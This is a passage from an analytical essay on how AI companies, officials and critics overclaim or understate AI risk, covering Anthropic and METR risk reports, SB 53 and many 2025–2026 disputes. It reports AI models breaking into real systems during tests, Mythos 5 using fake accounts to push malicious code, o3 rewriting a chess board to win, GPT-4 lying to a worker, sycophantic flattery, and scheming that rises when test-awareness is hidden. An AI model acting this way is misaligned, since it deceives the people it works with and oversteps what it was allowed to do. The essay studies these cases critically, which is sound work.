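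Cathedral stood to gain from dramatic results. It sells security tools to companies and the government, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with Cathedral and that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. These would be strong reasons to doubt Cathedral's claim if Anthropic had not confirmed the access. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, but that Anthropic could have handled better.

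### The Midas Project and OpenAI

The California law SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It allows fines for developers that violate their own safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. In February, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

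Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

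Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. This objection is strong even if OpenAI always intended its reading, because a company that can decide what its own rule means on the day it releases a model can choose whichever reading the model satisfies.

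OpenAI's defence also depends on its tests, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That model's ranking makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain, but a model can outrank its rivals and still be unable to work alone for long enough to need the safeguards.

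The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors often have good reasons for such silence, but it means a watchdog can file a detailed complaint under the law and not learn whether anyone has examined it.

OpenAI had earlier questioned its critics' independence. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that, while California was still considering SB 53, the company subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project for private communications and information about funders, especially Elon Musk, with whom OpenAI was in a legal dispute. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company was preserving evidence for that case and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The groups called the subpoenas intimidation.

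If a competitor funded a watchdog, that would be worth knowing because the money could influence which companies the watchdog investigates. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards would still depend on the wording of OpenAI's framework and on what the model can do.

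## How much certainty official AI assessments claim

At L'Aquila, officials answered an amateur's predictions with a promise that none of the scientists had made at their meeting. If critics affect AI companies and governments in the same way, we should expect their official statements about AI to sound more certain than the evidence allows when critics challenge them. An overclaim alone does not show that critics had this effect, because a company may also exaggerate to sell a product or avoid a lawsuit, or its staff may be wrong. A case supports the idea only if the wish to defeat a critic explains the overclaim at least as well as these other causes.

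### What evidence each phrase needs

Companies and officials tend to use a few stock phrases about safety, and some need much better evidence than others.

| Phrase | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | The chance of harm is below some level | An estimate, and a statement of the level |
| "We found no evidence of harm" | A search turned up nothing | A description of the search and of what it could have missed |
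| "We have ruled it out" | The chance is too small to affect any decision | Tests that would almost certainly have found the danger |
| "We have mitigated the problem" | There is less harm than before | Rates from before and after, measured in the same way |
| "Events proved the critics wrong" | Something the critics predicted did not happen | A prediction with a date, and the date has passed |

Ruling out a behavior is hardest. To be 95% sure that a model sabotages fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its tasks, a company would need to run about 300,000 tests without seeing any sabotage. The tests would also have to be so realistic that the model could not tell them from ordinary work.

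A claim of "low" risk is much safer for the company, because hardly anything that happens later could contradict it. Cotra complains that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on them.

### Anthropic's argument for "low"

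In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the models it had on 15 July 2026. The two that mattered most were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considered eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or copying itself out of the company's computers.

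*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's guide to the argument, explains that Anthropic considers three kinds of dangerous misalignment. For each, the company assesses how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and whether staff would stop the harm in time.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that staff already know about | Expected harm is low | Likely |
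| Unknown, severe faults that appear in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe faults that appear only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The "very unlikely" in the middle row combines four weaker judgements. Anthropic thinks such faults are "unlikely" based on each of two sources, its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. It thinks they are only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two others, its experiments with deliberately misaligned models and its knowledge of how it trained the current models.

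If the chance of such a fault starts at 20% and each of the four reasons independently halves the odds, together they would lower the chance to about 1.5%. But all four depend partly on staff being able to notice misconduct, so they may share a weakness. At worst, they would count as a single reason and lower the chance only to about 11%.

The first limitation Anthropic lists in its risk report is that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes. The company also wrote that the Hugging Face break-in had made it less confident in its experiments with misaligned models, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's incident with Mythos 5. It disclosed embarrassing mistakes too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and agents that had unmonitored access to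 sensitive resources. Anthropic would have left these out if its main aim had been to look certain.

### METR agrees, for a different reason

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

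The reason a model's risk is low determines how long that conclusion will last. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden hostile aims, and a 1% chance that it could carry them out. The risk is then 0.1%. If the next model is just as likely to be hostile but has a 30% chance of succeeding, the risk rises to 3%, even though the evidence about its aims is as good as before. A reader who thought that alignment training had kept the risk low would not expect the jump.

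Models are getting more capable quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. Assessors who judge a model safe because its abilities are limited therefore need to recheck more and more often, with less reliable measurements.

METR's agreement is not strong evidence either. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and were not confident that their methods would have revealed a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

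Anthropic's risk ratings became less reassuring as outside objections grew, which suggests that criticism did not push the company into claiming too much. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, with one disagreement that slightly reduced its confidence. In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR (2026) raised a more serious objection, that the alignment tests might miss misconduct if the model knew it was being tested. By August, Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Incidents probably had more to do with this change than METR's objections did. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents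 as its reason for raising the rating.

### Sixteen employees and a factor of two

Anthropic had weaker support for its claims about the danger from automated AI research. In February it rated this risk as very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". Even if all 16 answers had been genuine and unanimous, about one in six of the wider staff could still have disagreed. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but the February report gave readers little reason to believe it.

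In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the company's threshold for concern. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Staff thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

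Anthropic overclaimed by leaving out of the public version a doubt that its staff had written down. No critic had provoked the omission. A company that says it may have crossed its own threshold invites awkward questions from regulators and the public, which is a sufficient motive for leaving the doubt out. Staff may also have thought that a central estimate below two justified a plain "not yet", which would be less culpable.

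In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Faster individual work may not speed up research as much, since someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result.

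Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but the public must still take the conclusion, which is carefully hedged, largely on trust.

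### What Anthropic told Congress

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents as a result of this misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company later backed away from this claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything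 they did there.

Of all Anthropic's statements, this letter comes closest to what happened at L'Aquila. Outsiders were alarmed, and the company responded by completely ruling out the worrying explanation. But Congress can subpoena a company and pass laws against its interests, so legal exposure explains the letter at least as well as a wish to defeat critics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later agreed that the company could have handled it better.

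The initial count of incidents was also too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

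The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. A search that missed half of all incidents would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. But a search that missed a fifth of them would still have found all four about 41% of the time, and the known incidents may have been easier to spot than an unknown one. Anthropic found its error while preparing for METR's review, so the pressure of an outside review made the company's claim more accurate.

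Assessors can also agree about what a model did but disagree about what it means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. The two bodies disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected the test. Until someone separates these explanations, both bodies can safely claim only that the newer models behaved better in the test.

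### The testers who thought ChatGPT felt "off"

Warnings about chatbots have often been informal and unsupported by test scores. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed what they said even when they were wrong or in distress. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

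OpenAI explained in a post on 2 May how this had happened. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company went with the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and admitted in the post that this was the wrong call.

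The trial's numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because the trial measured whether users liked the model and people tend to like flattery. Good results could show that the update was popular, but they were hardly evidence against the testers' suspicion. The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence OpenAI had about whether the model was flattering users.

OpenAI engaged in a little boundary-work here by treating measurements as real evidence and an expert's impression as something less. But the case does not support the idea that critics provoke overclaiming, because OpenAI did not argue with the testers or announce that the model was free of the problem they had sensed. It overrode their concerns, probably through an honest error made more likely by the commercial appeal of a model that users enjoyed. Afterwards it promised to let such concerns block a release even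 when the measurements are good.

### "Mitigated"

In 2025, users and families began reporting much worse experiences. The New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, spent three weeks in May convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether he was deluded, and it kept reassuring him. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

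On 14 October Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. It would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages meant roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed them, since a great many people in a group that large would be in crisis in any week without a chatbot.

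The figures also do not show that OpenAI had mitigated anything, because they cover a single period. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, made this objection in the New York Times on 28 October. He welcomed the figures but pointed out that the company had not compared them with earlier months, and told it to prove that it had dealt with the problem.

OpenAI did publish one comparison, using more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health. According to its automated grading, a new version of GPT-5 gave the answers the company wanted 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. This large improvement deserves some credit, but OpenAI wrote the standard and graded the answers itself, and the test measured only what the model wrote. To learn how the change affected users, OpenAI would have needed to count crises among them before and after it, using the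 same method.

"Mitigate" only means to make something less severe, so Altman's statement may have been true, but a worried parent would probably have taken it to mean that the problem was solved. Pressure from critics played a part, because nobody would have needed reassurance without the reports of delusions and suicides. But Altman was not trying to refute those reports. In the same message announcing a looser product, he accepted that the problem had been serious and declared it dealt with, which makes commercial interest the better explanation. The lawsuit explains his statement less well, because a company worried mainly about its legal position would have had good reason not to mention serious mental health problems.

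### Google and LaMDA

An older dispute is a better example. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have feelings. Lemoine had talked with it at length and published an edited conversation in which it described a fear of being switched off. His claim was more about what Google might owe LaMDA than a warning of danger, but he too was disputing an official judgement.

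Lemoine's evidence was poor. Any model trained on enormous amounts of human writing can produce fluent sentences about fear, whether or not it feels anything. He had also asked leading questions. In one, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient.

Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the evidence and that it did not support Lemoine's claims. Its spokesman, Brian Gabriel, also made the stronger statement that there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)". He added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that Google knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. When the company dismissed Lemoine in July for breaking its confidentiality rules, it called his claims "wholly unfounded".

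The remark about the hundreds of engineers was boundary-work, since it presented Lemoine to the public as the odd one out among people qualified to judge. It was weak evidence about whether LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA would have written much the same things to all of them either way, so their reactions mostly reflected what they already believed about machines.

Google's claim that there was "lots of evidence against" LaMDA being sentient was probably too strong. There were good reasons for doubt, such as LaMDA's lack of a body and of lasting memory, but scientists had no accepted test for sentience in a machine. The philosopher David Chalmers, who took the question seriously, put the chance that language models of that time were conscious at under 10%. Lemoine's transcript gave no good reason to raise that estimate, but the estimate did not settle the matter. Google also had a commercial interest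 in people seeing its chatbot as a product. Most experts sincerely agreed with the company, but the form of its reply to a weak critic suggests that winning the argument mattered.

### "Effectively proven wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it less impressive than they had expected. Two days later David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, posted that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

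Sacks said that the critics had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the leading models had similar scores. This was fair evidence that no model had a runaway lead in the summer of 2025. But the best-known forecast of this kind, the scenario *AI 2027*, placed the decisive steps in 2027, so nobody could prove it wrong in August 2025.

Progress since then has been hard to reconcile with the officials' confidence. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. It put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55. This growth took only about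 seven months, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

By October 2026 METR also thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, roughly 80% by METR's own subjective estimate. That is an early form of the feedback that Sacks had presented as a failed prediction. On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", where Painter (2026) described the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. One part of Sacks's argument has held up better, because no company has moved far ahead of all the others.

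The two officials would have been overclaiming even if progress had stopped the next day, because the forecast dates had not yet arrived. They were also openly trying to defeat their critics, and Sacks used the label "doomer" against them. This is the clearest case of an overclaim accompanying an argument with outsiders, but it is less clear which caused which. The administration already wanted light regulation and saw the critics as an obstacle, so the officials may have cited a disappointing product launch because it suited that policy. They were also writing on social media, where nobody expected them to set out the evidence required in a risk report.

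### "Not a safe AI company"

In November 2026 critics also claimed categorically that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Their statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough.

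This does not contradict the "low" rating, because a company could pose little danger with the models it had in July and still be following a dangerous plan. Like "low", "not safe" is vague, since the signatories did not say how safe a company would have to be to qualify, or whether any company building such systems could.

Amodei had already answered much the same charges in October, in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei defended the February change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as strong biological safeguards and support for California's AI law. He argued that a careful company has to be at the frontier to raise standards for the rest. He also admitted some mistakes, called Calvin's criticism constructive, and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size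 did not get harsh criticism almost daily. He did not treat Calvin as unqualified or claim that the danger was under control.

So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, recounts a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead talked about Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's worries were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost at once. So8res is a severe critic of the company and chose the example to embarrass it, but Coxon was the best authority on his own views. Amodei claimed too much certainty about those views, which he could have checked by asking Coxon.

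## Counterclaims that official AI findings are exaggerated

Some critics call Anthropic reckless, but others think AI companies and evaluators make the technology sound more dangerous or capable than it is. Sceptics have challenged experiments in which AI models appeared to scheme, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, and Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. They found real faults in all three, but later results have made some of their conclusions out of date.

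### Scheming models and signing chimpanzees

By 2025, Apollo Research, Anthropic and others had published experiments in which language models lied, cheated or resisted being shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so the critics were staff of an official body.

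The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on scheming. Some of the best-known evidence was a single anecdote in which GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker it was blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

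Other studies had no comparison that could rule out an ordinary explanation. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, but the models may simply have been following instructions.

Researchers also lacked an agreed theory of what would count as scheming. Many gave a model two conflicting goals in a sinister story, such as one where it could blackmail an employee. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in much the same way without alarming anyone. Summerfield and colleagues also objected to the language of some papers. One paper concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, but a model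 that can do that might not recognise a test while taking it.

The critics accepted some of the findings and did not call scheming impossible or even unlikely. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a powerful chess program, and the critics thought this was enough to say that it often cheated. They also pointed out that a small, tight-knit community had written most of the papers, but this is a weaker criticism because it does not show that any of the results are wrong.

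A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it, but argued that only some claims need a comparison. Measuring how often a model misbehaves requires one, whereas a single example is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model always follows the rules. The researcher also defended describing models as having beliefs and desires, arguing that papers that avoided such language would be much harder for lay readers to follow, and that people can often understand a model as playing a character that has beliefs and desires. Both replies are reasonable, though a single example cannot show that a model misbehaves often.

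Summerfield and colleagues rejected the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They were right, because the size of a possible loss does not make a claim more likely to be true.

Later experiments met some of the critics' demands, including the demand for controlled comparisons. Apollo Research removed a model's thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and the rate of scheming rose from 13% to 24%. This suggests that tests can understate misbehaviour as well as exaggerate it.

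The incidents of 2026 also weakened the objection that models misbehave only in far-fetched scenarios. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 affected outsiders during the UK institute's tests. But those models seem to have been trying too hard to finish their assigned tasks, rather than covertly pursuing their own aims. The critics' demand that researchers distinguish scheming from overzealous obedience therefore still applies.

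### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR gives people and AI models the same software tasks. The version it used until November 2026 had 228 tasks. For about 70% of them, METR timed skilled professionals and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the rest it relied on experts' estimates. Each model then tried each task several times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

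Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes or less, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that people can safely give it a day's work.

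*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It projected that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from these figures. He objects that the tasks are artificial, that public solutions to some of them were probably in the models' training data, and that only about three people did each task. METR recruited most of these people through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. METR's own engineers fixed problems in its code 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

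METR has accepted many of these limits. In January, METR (2026) wrote that people overstate the precision of its measurements, and that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use tasks than on software tasks. In March, METR (2026) disclosed a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and tested how much other choices affected its estimates. In November, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times.

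| Objection | Later evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are tidier than real work. | METR agrees, and found that models did worse on messier tasks. | It still stands. |
| Models may have seen some tasks in training. | Leaving out public tasks changed most horizons by 5–10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to about 7. | It matters for some models, but not for most. |
| The human times are unreliable. | A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. | It stands for any single horizon. |
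| The error bars leave out doubts about human times. | Including those doubts widened them by 14%. | It was correct, but the effect is small. |

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were five times too long, a 12-hour horizon would really be 2.4 hours, but at one doubling every seven months models would make up the difference in about 16 months. Witkin replies that the errors may be larger for long tasks. If METR's times were correct for the shortest tasks but ten times too long for the longest, a measured 10,000-fold rise would really be a 1,000-fold rise, and the true doubling time would be a little over nine months instead of seven, which is still very fast.

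All of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. One correction, counting people's failed attempts, raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. In its January revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend.

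Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found another problem with reading the graph. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* shows that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

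Sceptics who expected the growth to stop have so far been wrong. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that after METR revised its tasks in November, the best models' horizon was about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but Cotra's forecast was clearly not too high.

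The objection that AI performance on software tasks is weak evidence of performance on other work has held up better. METR's new tasks included some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed.

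### Mythos and the cheap models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a "leap" in its ability to find software flaws and exploit them in attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so they could fix their software before others had similar models.

The security startup AISLE soon published a counterclaim, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which Fort reported that small, cheap models with publicly available weights had recovered much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. Fort concluded that the expertise built into the surrounding system mattered more than the model. AISLE sells such systems, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Anthropic did in its own.

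AISLE had given the small models the relevant pieces of code, while Mythos had to search for them. In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a reader added that the models had recognised the flaw in all 18 trials with flawed code but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 trials with sound code. If 1 piece of code in 1,000 had a serious flaw, models with that record would flag it along with about 666 sound pieces, and someone would have to check them all.

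Fort had written that Mythos did not settle the question, but The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, claimed much more than his evidence supported. AISLE later built a simple system that found one of the showcased flaws without being told where to look. This supports Fort's point about systems, but the flaw was one of the easier ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two abilities. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics saw little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on results from an early, weaker version of Mythos.

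The evidence of a leap in finding software flaws was much less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded far more serious flaws in April and May than in the previous year, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search. When Mythos examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. But this is weak evidence about Mythos, because even an excellent tool finds little in code after other tools have helped remove most of the flaws.

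The UK AI Security Institute's tests mostly measured whether models could carry out a whole attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over one of the institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once. In December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss these models' hacking ability as hype, although the result does not show that they could beat an alert security team. Sceptics were right, however, that Anthropic's lead would be short.

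### What happened to the flaws

The security firm VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's figures on the software flaws found by its Mythos model. Anthropic had announced that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws and that developers had published 88 security notices, but its public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws and did not change for almost three weeks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in November, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. After five months of checking, VulnCheck called AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws but said that Anthropic's published figures were inconsistent.

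By VulnCheck's count, developers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws. Anthropic (2026) put the number at 629 of 5,087 on 2 November, or about 12%, and noted that some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice. Some flaws with no public record of a fix may therefore have been fixed. The Belfer Center's count of companies' responses has the same limitation.

Neither percentage shows how many of the flaws are real. Anthropic counts a flaw as reported once it has sent the report, whether or not the maintainer agrees that the flaw is real. It also says that maintainers are receiving more reports than before. If most of the flaws are real, a low repair rate increases the danger, because attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws before anyone fixes them. VulnCheck's count is therefore a good criticism of how much Project Glasswing had achieved, but poor evidence that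 Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do.

### Do accusations of hype make assessors overclaim danger?

These disputes provide little evidence that assessors accused of hype respond by making the danger sound greater. METR answered its critics by disclosing an error that had made models look better than they were, and by adding tasks that models did badly on. The UK institute listed the conditions that had made its December test easier. Anthropic opened a ledger that VulnCheck could use to criticise it.

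Anthropic's April announcement is the most likely example of an overclaim, because it described a leap in two abilities and the evidence was strong for only one. But Anthropic made the claim before AISLE or VulnCheck had challenged it, and had other reasons to make it. Calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound like an impressive product, and Anthropic may sincerely have wanted software companies to hurry. Witkin, one of the sceptics, also went beyond the evidence, with less excuse, by dismissing a flawed measurement as worthless.

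Assessors may be more tempted to overclaim after a result proves sceptics wrong. Suppose a sceptic says no AI could take over a company's network, and an institute then shows a model doing so in a simulation without defenders. The institute has refuted the sceptic, but a minister who reads only the headline may conclude that AI can now break into any company. To support that conclusion, the institute would have to repeat the test on many different networks with people trying to stop the attack.

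## How assessors can answer critics without overclaiming

An assessor who has shown that a critic is wrong still has to tell the public how large the danger is and how much about it is unknown. Officials often leave out the uncertainty because they expect it to cause panic or reduce trust, as British ministers did over mad cow disease. Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than officials fear, though most measured only how people reacted to a short text.

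### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?
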